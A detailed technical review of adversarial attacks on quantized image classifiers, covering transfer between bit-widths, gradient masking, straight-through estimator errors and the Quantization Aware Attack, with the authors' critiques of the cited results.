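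### Separating the two explanations

At 2 and 4 bits, BIM examples worked no better on networks with rounded weights and full-precision activations than on networks that round both. This is a partial test of whether activation rounding is the main obstacle to transfer. If it were, the networks with full-precision activations should have been much easier targets, because they have no step that could round away a change in an activation. Something else must have limited transfer to them at these bit widths.

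Coarse weights do not seem to be the obstacle to transfer either. Bernhard and colleagues also used the network with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations as the surrogate. Its BIM examples cut the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%, while examples from surrogates with 2 to 4 bits for both weights and activations left it with at least 30%. On SVHN, the 1-bit-weight surrogate's examples left 49% accuracy, which again was not unusually poor transfer.

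For most of these pairs, separate training remains the simplest explanation. If so, gradient misalignment fairly describes the failure, but quantization may not have caused the misalignment.

The fully binarized target kept 64% accuracy under BIM whether the examples came from the full-precision network or from the network that shared its 1-bit weights but not its 1-bit activations. Matching the precision of the weights alone therefore did not help the attacker. A 1-bit activation has only one boundary between its two levels, so rounding may erase most small changes. The cosines were also lowest for this network, which means the measurements fit both explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep one set of trained weights and round the activations to progressively fewer bits, so that retraining could not explain any loss of transfer.

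### Attacks that fail on their own surrogate

Gradient masking appears when Bernhard and colleagues attack each network directly. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column gives the range over four networks with 1- to 4-bit weights and full-precision activations.

| Direct attack | 32-bit | 1-bit, both rounded | 2-bit, both rounded | 3-bit, both rounded | 4-bit, both rounded | Only weights rounded |
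|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 17 | 18 | 11–19 |
| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 6–8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5–6 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 76 | 73 | 0 |

BIM lowers the fully binarized network's accuracy from 79% to 66%, while SPSA, with the same 0.03 limit on pixel changes, lowers it to 16%. BIM alone therefore overstates the network's robustness, because for about half of the images an adversarial example existed within that limit and BIM failed to find it. Carlini-Wagner lowers accuracy further, to 11%, but its result is not directly comparable because its largest pixel change averaged 0.08 here.

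ZOO fails for a different reason. It estimates a slope by moving a pixel value a small amount h in each direction and dividing the difference between the two results by 2h. If a pixel directly sets a 2-bit activation and h = 0.0001, both queries at 0.40 give 1/3, so the estimated slope is 0. At 0.50, the queries fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and the estimate is (1/3)/0.0002, or about 1,667. Neither estimate helps the attacker. Rounding the weights does not create such steps, and ZOO reduced every network with only its weights rounded to 0% accuracy. On SVHN, it again reduced those networks to 0%, but left the ones with rounded activations at 82% to 94%.

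SPSA changes all the pixels at once, uses larger changes of 0.01 and averages over 128 random directions. Some of those changes cross boundaries and others don't, so the average still contains useful information about the slope. Bernhard and colleagues likewise suppose that SPSA works better because its design suits noisy functions.

The few ZOO attacks that succeeded on networks with rounded activations needed very small perturbations. On the 2-bit network, the average Euclidean distance was 0.13, compared with 0.72 on the full-precision network. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO estimated the true gradient better than the STE did around these images. Selection could also explain the small distances, since ZOO lowered the 2-bit network's accuracy by only about 4 points and the images it succeeded on may already have been very close to a class boundary.

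### An early claim of robustness

Before these measurements, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) had argued in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that binarization could protect a network. They trained small convolutional classifiers on MNIST, kept the first layer in full precision, and restricted the hidden weights and activations to −1 and 1. Under FGSM with a very large perturbation of 0.3, the largest full-precision network kept 17% accuracy and the largest binarized one kept 78%.

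Galloway and colleagues traced much of this advantage to masking. Weights of −1 and 1 are larger than typical trained weights, and in one of their binarized networks the final class scores were about four times as large as normal. Large scores push the outputs of the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss vanishes. When they trained the networks with a small scaling factor in the hidden layers, the largest binarized network kept only 16% and lost its whole advantage over full precision.

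A transfer attack exposed the same weakness. Galloway and colleagues trained a small full-precision surrogate on the target's answers, starting from 150 images. With the same budget of 0.3, FGSM examples from this surrogate reduced the largest unscaled binarized network's accuracy to 39%, compared with 78% under a direct attack with full knowledge of its weights. This indicates that the target's own gradients were misleading, because the direct attack should otherwise have been at least as effective.

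In these transfer tests, the full-precision MNIST networks kept 73% to 79% accuracy, more than the binarized ones. On CIFAR-10, full-precision and scaled binarized networks kept nearly the same accuracy, between 20% and 23%. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that transfer attacks from full-precision surrogates often succeed more against quantized targets than against unquantized ones. The MNIST result fits this claim, but the CIFAR-10 result does not, nor do the experiments of Bernhard and colleagues, in which 1-bit targets were the hardest to attack by transfer.

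To test the second part of the claim, about randomness, Galloway and colleagues chose the binary weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. After 100 steps of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, every full-precision network without adversarial training (training on attacked images) had 0% accuracy, while one randomized network had 71%. After 1,000 steps, that network had 38%. Lin and colleagues object that such a network needs random-number hardware and gives a false sense of security because its changing gradients mislead the attacker. An attacker can counter the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a standard method called expectation over transformation.

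### Repairing the attacker's gradients

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, showed that a single number can undo much of the masking. Let s be the network's vector of class scores, p the probabilities that softmax computes from them, y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the usual loss is

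∇ₓL = (p − y)ᵀ J.

If the network assigns the correct class a probability of almost 1, p − y is almost zero and so is the gradient, whatever J contains. Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the scores by a positive number β before the softmax. This changes the gradient to β(p(β) − y)ᵀ J but leaves the order of the scores, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

If two classes have scores of 200 and 0, 32-bit arithmetic rounds their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no sign to use. Multiplying the scores by β = 0.01 reduces them to 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The factor β also shrinks the gradient, but this does no harm because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

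They give two ways to choose β. The first sets β to the inverse of the average singular value of J, so that the network neither stretches nor shrinks signals much on average, and then ensures that the correct class's probability is at most 0.99. The second searches for the β that maximizes the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, so that the gradient responds strongly to small changes in the image.

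They tested both on networks in which every layer was binary, using a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The table gives percent adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, with β chosen by the first method.

| Network | Ordinary PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, 1-bit weights | 43.14 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 8.57 | 0.03 |
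| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 78.01 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50, 1-bit weights and activations | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Restarting ordinary PGD from 20 random points was much less effective than rescaling, and the VGG-16 with 1-bit weights and activations still had 59.26% accuracy. Rescaling did not break networks that were truly robust. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights had 41.34% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 40.76% under the rescaled version.

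Saturated probabilities also help explain why Carlini-Wagner succeeded where BIM failed. Carlini-Wagner's loss uses the difference between two class scores, which doesn't flatten out when the probabilities reach 0 and 1. This is a more likely reason than the STE, which Bernhard and colleagues credit, because BIM has to differentiate through the same rounded activations and needs an approximation too. When Gupta and Ajanthan gave PGD a loss built from score differences, without choosing any β, their ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0% with 1-bit weights and to 4.57% with 1-bit weights and activations.

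Gupta and Ajanthan found strong masking in networks with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations, while Bernhard and colleagues found none. This may be because Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers in full precision. Binary ImageNet networks normally do the same and also add scaling factors in each layer. Gupta and Ajanthan report that these networks showed no masking and that ordinary FGSM and PGD broke them completely. Masking seems to depend on how a network scales its signals as well as on its bit-width.

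Repaired gradients are not enough for a transfer attack. Gupta and Ajanthan measured success on the attacked network itself, and in earlier work by Bernhard and colleagues, SPSA examples fooled a fully binarized network but transferred badly.

### Errors of the straight-through estimator

Doubts about using the STE for attacks go back at least to *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018). According to Bernhard and colleagues, Khalil's team noted that STE gradients may not represent the true gradients, and used an exact search by integer programming instead. The search worked well on MNIST but took too much computation for large networks.

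More recent criticism comes from research on training. *Q-MINO* (2026) calls the mismatch between the rounded forward pass and the smooth backward pass a structural flaw that is especially serious at 4 and 2 bits. Yang and Aamodt (2025) are less critical in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, where they treat the STE's gradients as mostly accurate but biased, with occasional steps in a wrong direction. Their method moves the weights slightly forwards and backwards along a mixture of the STE's direction and random noise, compares the two losses, and scales the update by the difference. If the STE's direction doesn't affect the loss, its contribution disappears. With the same number of training steps, this raised the accuracy of quantized ResNets by 1% to 2%, a modest gain consistent with their view of the STE.

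*JacQuant* (Yi, Vivekraja and colleagues, 2026) locates the error more precisely. The paper adds a random offset of up to half a step before rounding, subtracts it afterwards, and considers the average result. For 0.40 at 2 bits, a fifth of the offsets push the value past 0.50, so the average is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.40. The averaged quantizer returns its input, so its slope is 1, as the STE assumes. Near the ends of the range, where values are clipped, the slope falls towards 0 and an STE that always uses 1 is wrong. The common version of the STE, which sets the derivative to zero beyond the clipping range, already avoids part of this error.

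The STE therefore describes the average effect of rounding, but the effect on a single perturbation depends on the rounding boundaries near the values it changes. Quantization shift has the same gap between average and individual effects. An attacker can follow a gradient that is right on average and still produce a change that the next rounding step erases.

Chen and colleagues correct the STE in a different place from Yi and colleagues. Their default substitute derivative is about 0.03 in the middle of a level and 1 at a boundary, while Yi and colleagues keep it near 1 throughout the interior of the range. Both groups report better training than with the STE at very low bit-widths, so these results don't show which derivative is closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues also found that imitating the staircase too closely makes training worse, because the gradients vanish on the flat parts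 and become unstable near the jumps.

These four papers study training weights rather than perturbing images, and an attack has to pass through rounded activations in one layer after another. The direct attacks by Bernhard and colleagues roughly indicate how much the STE's errors weaken an attack. At 2 to 4 bits, BIM with the STE reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 6% and 11%, while SPSA, which does not use the STE, reduced it to 0%.

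## Results when the architecture also differs, 2023 and 2024

An attacker who doesn't know a target's bit-width usually doesn't know its architecture either, yet most early evidence on transfer between precisions came from sources and targets with the same architecture. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that such transfer is poor only when the architectures match, and that a surrogate with very few bits becomes the better choice when they differ. Their figures support using a low-bit surrogate better than they support the claimed difference between the two cases.

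### Two ResNets at six bit-widths

The experiment used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have similar building blocks and differ mainly in depth. Yang and colleagues attacked each network at 32, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits, using the 32-bit and 2-bit versions as surrogates. They made the adversarial examples with MIM and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

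| Surrogate | Target | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 5-bit | 8-bit | 32-bit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-18 | 85.4 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-34 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 95.6 |
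| ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-18 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | ResNet-18 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-34 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-34 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 83.0 |

Within one architecture, attacks succeed less often when the surrogate and target differ in precision. Adversarial examples made on the 32-bit ResNet-18 fool that model on every image but fool its 2-bit version on only 85.4%. The drop is smaller in the other direction, from 100% on the 2-bit surrogate itself to 91.8% on the 32-bit version. The effect is in the same direction as Bernhard and colleagues found, though 85.4% would not usually be considered very poor transfer.

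The ResNet-34 targets fall into two groups. Attacks from the 32-bit surrogate succeed on 99.2% of images against the 8-bit target and 78.8% against the 5-bit target, and the rate hardly changes from there down to 2 bits. The 2-bit surrogate shows the reverse pattern. Rounding alone would probably produce a more gradual change. Shared weights could explain the jump if the 8-bit network is close to a copy of the 32-bit one and the networks with 5 bits or fewer share a training history.

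A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 can't share a full set of weights, so the last four rows test precision more cleanly. From ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, the 2-bit surrogate does better on every target and averages 93.5% against 85.7%. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, it averages 83.0% against 79.2%. In this direction it is slightly worse on the 8-bit target, with 81.0% against 82.1%, although Yang and colleagues write that it falls behind only on the 32-bit one. If they used the same 1,000 images as in their main ImageNet tests, the 8-bit gap is 11 images and could be chance.

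The averages also depend on the choice of targets, four of which have 5 bits or fewer. On the 32-bit and 8-bit targets alone, the 2-bit surrogate leads by about 3 points when attacks transfer from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 and trails by about 2 points in the other direction. On the 2-bit targets, it leads by 14.7 and 11.0 points. This evidence gives an attacker who expects an 8-bit chip little reason to prefer a 2-bit surrogate.

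The 2-bit surrogate has a higher average than the 32-bit surrogate both within and across architectures, although Yang and colleagues summarize the experiment by saying that quantization harms transfer within an architecture and benefits it across architectures. For ResNet-34 surrogates, the 2-bit lead is 9.9 points on ResNet-34 targets and 7.8 points on ResNet-18 targets; for ResNet-18 surrogates, the leads are 5.2 and 3.8 points. The difference across architectures is that the 32-bit surrogate loses its near-perfect scores on 32-bit and 8-bit targets. Those scores come from attacking the same network or one very close to it, which an attacker with no knowledge of the target cannot rely on.

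Matching the surrogate's precision to the target's still helps when their architectures differ, though less. Changing the target from 32-bit to 2-bit shifts the comparison in the 2-bit surrogate's favour by 12.5 points when attacks transfer from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and by 13.5 points from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34. When the surrogate and target share an architecture, the shift is 22.8 points for ResNet-18 and 36.0 for ResNet-34.

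### Targets outside the ResNet family

Testing with two ResNets is an easy test of whether an attack transfers to an unknown architecture. Ravikumar and colleagues found that full-precision ResNets were easier targets for transfer attacks than the other designs they tried, and advised defenders to avoid them.

Yang and colleagues also tested the ordinary 32-bit and 2-bit surrogates on seven full-precision ImageNet classifiers, including Inception and VGG networks. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 labels appear to be swapped in that table, because its ResNet-18 figures match the ResNet-34 figures in the main results. With the labels corrected, ResNet-34 averages 65.4% at 2 bits and 58.2% at 32 bits, and ResNet-18 averages 59.7% at 2 bits and 56.8% at 32 bits.

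The 2-bit ResNet-18's advantage over its 32-bit version is largest on the three Inception-type targets, at 4 to 13 points, but it does slightly worse on the two deeper ResNets. All seven targets are 32-bit networks, so matching precision cannot explain the gain. This is better evidence for the 2-bit surrogate than the experiment with two ResNets, because it includes unrelated designs and its choice of targets does not favour low-bit surrogates. Yang and colleagues link the gain to a flatter loss surface.

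### Five attacks on smaller networks

Shrestha and Großmann (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about transfer in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*. They trained an eight-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, each in full precision and at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits, with the DoReFa-Net quantizer. They used these networks as sources for attacks on larger networks and networks of another design. The CIFAR-10 targets were ResNet44 (658,000 parameters, compared with ResNet20's 269,000) and an 11-layer convolutional network with 4.5 million parameters. Each test used 1,000 images that both source and target had classified correctly, so ordinary errors did not count as successful attacks.

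Three of the five attacks were FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and universal perturbations. The fourth, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), finds the pixels that would do most to push the image towards a wrong class and makes large changes to only a few of them. The fifth, the Boundary Attack, uses only the network's predicted class. It starts from a random image that the network doesn't assign to the original's class and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the predicted class wrong.

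Transfer between the versions of ResNet20 was poor for all five, although universal perturbations did better than FGSM. Universal perturbations also had a larger limit on CIFAR-10, 0.1 (about 25/255) compared with 0.05 for FGSM. Shrestha and Großmann justify the difference by arguing that people can still recognize an image after a large universal perturbation. On MNIST with a limit of 0.6, the digits stayed legible under the universal perturbation but not under FGSM. So the better transfer may come from the larger change that the method permits.

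The Boundary Attack succeeded almost every time on its source network, but its examples failed on other networks. Shrestha and Großmann reason that the search moves towards the original image, and hence in the wrong direction. This isn't convincing, because the target receives only the final image, however the search reached it. A simpler explanation is that the search leaves mostly random noise, reduced as far as possible while the source network still misclassifies the image, and there is no particular reason for another network to make the same mistake.

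For universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, the 1-bit ResNet20 was the best source on average and the full-precision version was the worst. The ranking stayed the same when the targets were versions of ResNet44 or of the 11-layer network. The other attacks produced different rankings, which also stayed the same across target architectures with few exceptions, some of them for JSMA. Transfer was no better between networks of the same architecture than between networks of different architectures.

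Shrestha and Großmann conclude that attackers can estimate their success on an unknown model by testing an attack among their own copies at different bit-widths. But a stable ranking of those copies only shows which sources to use, not how often the attack will work.

### Effects that rounding cannot explain

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), the sequel to *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability*, tested each network of the same two designs on adversarial examples made on that same network. The table gives some of the results for ResNet20. Accuracies are in percent, and the last row gives the average Euclidean distance of the successful examples from the original images.

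| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 1-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | 12-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 89.1 | 83.4 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 11.9 | 13.7 | 20.6 | 29.2 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 36.7 |
| Accuracy under universal perturbation | 17.6 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 19.2 | 29.7 | 17.5 |
| Distance, Carlini-Wagner | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

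The paper concludes that quantization offers some resistance to direct attacks, because rounding activations filters out small changes. The Carlini-Wagner distances fit this explanation, since the attack has to change the image about seven times as much on the 1-bit network as on the full-precision one. The FGSM results contradict it, since the 16-bit network resists FGSM best and the 1-bit network barely resists it, which is the opposite of what filtering would produce.

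Rounding to 16 bits changes a value between 0 and 1 by less than 0.00001, which can hardly explain a 5-point drop in ordinary accuracy or a tripling of accuracy under FGSM. DoReFa-Net also clips activations and rescales weights at every bit-width, and each network was trained separately from scratch. These differences probably account for much of the gap between the full-precision ResNet20 and the others.

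Clipping and scaling may also explain part of the ranking of sources. In the transfer tests, six of the seven targets in each average used DoReFa-Net, and the full-precision network was the only source that did not. Its last place for universal perturbations could be due as much to a mismatch with the targets in clipping and scaling as to one in precision.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's poor transfer can also be explained without quantization. The examples it generated on the full-precision network were a distance of only 0.11 from the original images, and examples with similarly small changes rarely transferred even between the full-precision copies of ResNet18 that Ravikumar and colleagues trained. Shrestha and Großmann kept the attack's confidence parameter κ at 5 because higher values made most of their images unrecognizable.

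### Agreement and conflict

Both studies are evidence against using a full-precision surrogate by default. With MIM on ImageNet, the 2-bit surrogate had the better average in all four pairings of ResNets, and with universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, the 1-bit source ranked first. Both studies also suggest that a good source remains good when the target's architecture changes. However, the ImageNet experiment compares only two surrogates of each architecture, so its ranking is only weak evidence for this.

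The 2023 and 2024 results agree more than they first appear to on the value of a shared architecture. Adversarial examples made on the 32-bit ResNet-34 fool the 2-bit ResNet-34 on 76.7% of images, and those made on the 32-bit ResNet-18 fool it on 78.2%. With this large a difference in precision, sharing an architecture did not help the attacker against the 2-bit ResNet-34, but it raised the success rate against the 2-bit ResNet-18 by about 5 percentage points.

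Later experiments with adversarial patches support the same conclusion. A patch is a small, conspicuous square that replaces part of the image, and its pixels can change by any amount. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made 6-by-6-pixel patches on a 32-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The patches fooled that network on 87.2% of images and its 2-bit version on 74.2%. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), patches from a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled a 2-bit ResNet-56 on 75.2% and a 2-bit VGG-19 on 70.2%. Changing the architecture as well as the precision therefore lowered the success rate by at most 4 points compared with the 2-bit ResNet-20. All these patches came from 32-bit surrogates, so the results don't show whether a low-bit surrogate would have done better.

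Success rates in the ImageNet experiment never fall below 76%, but Shrestha and Großmann call transfer poor for every attack. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the attacks. MIM is a ten-step attack designed to transfer, whereas Shrestha and Großmann tested no multi-step attack of that kind. *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of small devices, likewise found that transfer depended heavily on which attack was paired with which model. An attacker can also change nearly ninety times as many pixel values in the ImageNet images as in CIFAR-10 images.

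The success of the 1-bit source is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Matachana and colleagues, who also studied universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, got better transfer from full precision than from 2- to 4-bit networks, and Bernhard and colleagues found their 1-bit network nearly useless as a surrogate. One possible reason is that the attack had usable gradients on the 1-bit ResNet20, whose accuracy fell to 11.0% under its own universal perturbations, while BIM barely worked on the earlier 1-bit network. The 1-bit MNIST network also resisted direct attack, keeping 68.3% accuracy under its own universal perturbations, compared with 11.4% in full precision. It is therefore doubtful that the 1-bit advantage extends to MNIST.

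Yang and colleagues' 2-bit surrogates were also fully vulnerable to attacks crafted on them. An attacker can check for this vulnerability before choosing a low-bit surrogate, but it does not guarantee transfer, as the SPSA examples from Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network showed.

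## Fine-tuning one surrogate at two precisions

An iterative attack on a 2-bit surrogate can still overfit its images to that network's rounding. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this with Quantization Aware Attack (QAA), which fine-tunes a 2-bit surrogate to work both with and without activation rounding, then switches between these two states while crafting each image. Their stated objective also includes a full-precision network, but the main version of QAA never runs one.

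### An average over unknown targets

Because the attacker doesn't know the target's bit-width q or architecture m, Yang and colleagues define the aim as an average over both. For an image x with label y, the attacker wants the perturbation δ that gives the largest value of

Σ P(f(x + δ) ≠ y | q, m) · p(q) · p(m),

summed over all bit-widths and architectures. P is the probability of fooling a target with bit-width q and architecture m, while p(q) and p(m) are the chances of meeting each. Suppose, with invented numbers and a single architecture, that 70% of targets have 8 bits and 30% have 2. An attack that fools the first kind on 60% of images and the second on 80% scores 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%. Multiplying p(q) by p(m) treats the two as independent. That is doubtful for small devices, where the chip limits both the bit-width and the size of the network.

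The attacker can't compute this average without the targets, and so raises the loss of a surrogate instead. To make one surrogate stand in for several bit-widths, QAA's general objective is to find weights w and rounding parameters θ that minimize

Σ L(f(xᵢ; w, θ, q), yᵢ),

summed over the training images i and the bit-widths q. Every term uses the same weights, rounded to a different number of bits, so training has to find weights that classify well at all of them. The terms count equally. An attacker who expects an 8-bit chip has no way to use that knowledge here, because p(q) has disappeared. The sum over architectures has disappeared too, since the surrogate has only one.

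Each extra bit-width requires another forward and backward pass for each batch of images, and it can also lower accuracy. In *Switchable Precision Neural Networks*, Guerra, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) trained a narrow ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet to run at several precisions. Its accuracy with 2-bit weights and activations was 41.3% when it was trained for four combinations of weight and activation precision, and 37.7% when it was trained for sixteen.

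Yang and colleagues therefore keep only two terms:

Σ [L(f(xᵢ; w, 32), yᵢ) + L(f(xᵢ; w, θ, 2), yᵢ)].

They chose 32 and 2 bits as the two extremes, and left out 1 bit because 1-bit networks are hard to train on ImageNet without special techniques. Some evidence suggests that training at the extremes also covers the bit-widths in between. In *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 2 and 8 bits only. It was between 93.5% and 94.0% accurate at every bit-width from 3 to 7, but only 10% accurate at 1 bit, no better than guessing. These figures are for clean images, so they don't show that an attack would transfer equally well to the bit-widths in between.

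### Why the weights stay at 2 bits

The second obstacle is batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation to keep the signal at a steady scale. During training, the layer computes both statistics from the current batch and keeps a running average of each. The network uses these averages after training, when images may arrive one at a time.

When the network alternates between two precisions, both contribute to the same running average. If a channel's mean is 1 at one precision and 2 at the other, the stored mean settles near 1.5, which is wrong for both. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the twentieth layer of two ResNet-34 networks, one trained in full precision and one at 2 bits. The two networks' stored means and variances differ greatly from channel to channel.

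Researchers who train networks for several precisions had already run into this problem. Yu and colleagues report that training failed to converge when all bit-widths shared their batch normalization. Guerra and colleagues describe a milder failure, in which training proceeds normally but the stored statistics spoil the results on test images. Both groups adopted the remedy of keeping a separate copy of the batch-normalization layers for each bit-width, which they took from *Slimmable Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on networks with an adjustable number of channels. These layers usually make up less than 1% of a model, so the copies take little space.

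QAA avoids the problem by keeping the weights at 2 bits throughout and changing only the precision of the activations. Yang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the network rounds its activations after batch normalization. That is true within one layer, but the rounded activations enter the next layer, which has its own batch normalization. If activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to 2 bits with evenly spaced levels leaves their mean at 0.5 and raises their variance from 0.083 to 0.102. The next layer's stored variance would be off by up to about a fifth, which is probably a much smaller error than changing the weight precision causes.

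In the closest precedent, Guerra and colleagues didn't rely on this argument. They trained a network with 1-bit weights and a choice of 1-, 3-, 8- or 32-bit activations, and still gave each choice its own batch normalization. When they tested shared batch normalization on another network, accuracy soon stopped improving. However, that network also switched the precision of its weights, so the test doesn't show whether switching activation precision alone would cause this problem. They also warn that unrounded activations sometimes need clipping to the same range as the rounded ones, or training can diverge. QAA's pseudocode doesn't include this clipping.

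The best threshold for clipping large values depends on the number of bits. *AdaBits* (2019) proposes a separate set of thresholds for each bit-width, which adds less than 0.1% to the model's size. QAA needs only one set, because its weights always have 2 bits and its activations either have 2 bits or aren't rounded.

### One epoch of alternating batches

The attacker starts with a pretrained 2-bit network. For ResNet-34, Yang and colleagues used one released by Li, Dong and Wang (*Additive Powers-of-Two Quantization*, 2019). Its quantizer shifts and scales each layer's weights to mean 0 and variance 1, clips them at a learned threshold t, and rounds them to −t, 0 or t, using three of the four values that two bits can represent. Activations can be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 times their own threshold. The first and last layers stay at 8 bits.

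Li and colleagues initialized their 5-bit networks with full-precision weights and their 4-bit networks with the 5-bit weights. If they continued this way down to 2 bits, the surrogate and other networks from the same release share a training history. This would fit the earlier transfer results for ResNet-34, where success rates changed abruptly between 8 and 5 bits.

Fine-tuning passes through the training images once, in batches of 128 with a learning rate of 0.01. On the first batch, the network multiplies its 2-bit weights by unrounded activations, computes the loss and updates the weights. On the second batch, it rounds the activations to 2 bits as well, and the update also adjusts the activation-rounding parameters. The remaining batches alternate between these two states. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one pass gives roughly 5,000 updates in each state.

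Writing ŵ for the 2-bit weights, a for unrounded activations and â for 2-bit ones, the algorithm therefore trains on

Σ [L(f(xᵢ; ŵ, a), yᵢ) + L(f(xᵢ; ŵ, â), yᵢ)],

with each batch contributing to only one of the terms. Both terms contain ŵ. The stated objective has a 32-bit model in its first term, but the algorithm never restores 32-bit weights, even though QAT keeps a full-precision master copy of them. "Multiple bit-widths" in QAA thus means two activation states of one 2-bit-weight network. Nothing in the fine-tuning exposes the surrogate to 8-bit weights, or to 3-, 4- or 5-bit ones.

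### Ten steps in two states

The attack uses the same alternation. Each image gets ten iterations, with unrounded activations in the odd-numbered ones and 2-bit activations in the rest. Any iterative method can supply the update rule, because QAA changes only the network that provides the gradient. An earlier defence, Double-Win Quant (2021), also switches precision while a network runs, but does so at random to protect the target.

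During the attack only the rounded activations need the STE, while fine-tuning needs it for the rounded weights too.

| Stage | Weights | Activations | Rounding that needs the STE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, odd batches | 2-bit | Unrounded | Weights |
| Fine-tuning, even batches | 2-bit | 2-bit | Weights and activations |
| Attack, odd iterations | 2-bit | Unrounded | None |
| Attack, even iterations | 2-bit | 2-bit | Activations |

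Half of the attack's gradients are therefore exact for the network that produces them, whereas an attack on an ordinary 2-bit surrogate relies on the STE in every iteration.

A toy network with invented numbers shows how the two states interact. It has two pixels, x₁ = 0.48 and x₂ = 0.32, and a single layer with weights of 1 and −1 that computes a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. In the rounded state, each activation moves to the nearest of the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The correct output is (1, 0), and the loss is L = (q₁ − 1)² + q₂², where q₁ and q₂ are the activations after any rounding. With the STE's derivative of 1 for rounding, the gradients in both states are

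∂L/∂x₁ = 2(q₁ − 1) + 2q₂ and ∂L/∂x₂ = 2(q₁ − 1) − 2q₂.

The attack is MIM with μ = 1 and steps of 0.01.

| | Iteration 1, unrounded | Iteration 2, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels before the step | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Activations a₁, a₂ | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.16 |
| Outputs q₁, q₂ | 0.80, 0.16 | 1, 0.25 |
| Gradient | −0.08, −0.72 | 0.50, −0.50 |
| Gradient divided by the sum of its absolute values | −0.1, −0.9 | 0.5, −0.5 |
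| Running total | −0.1, −0.9 | 0.4, −1.4 |
| Pixels after the step | 0.47, 0.31 | 0.48, 0.30 |

Lowering x₂ helps in both states, so x₂ falls twice. Lowering x₁ helps only in the first, so x₁ goes down and then returns to its original value. Alternation approximates an average over precisions because, over ten iterations, changes that help in both states tend to accumulate up to the budget, while those that help in only one tend to cancel.

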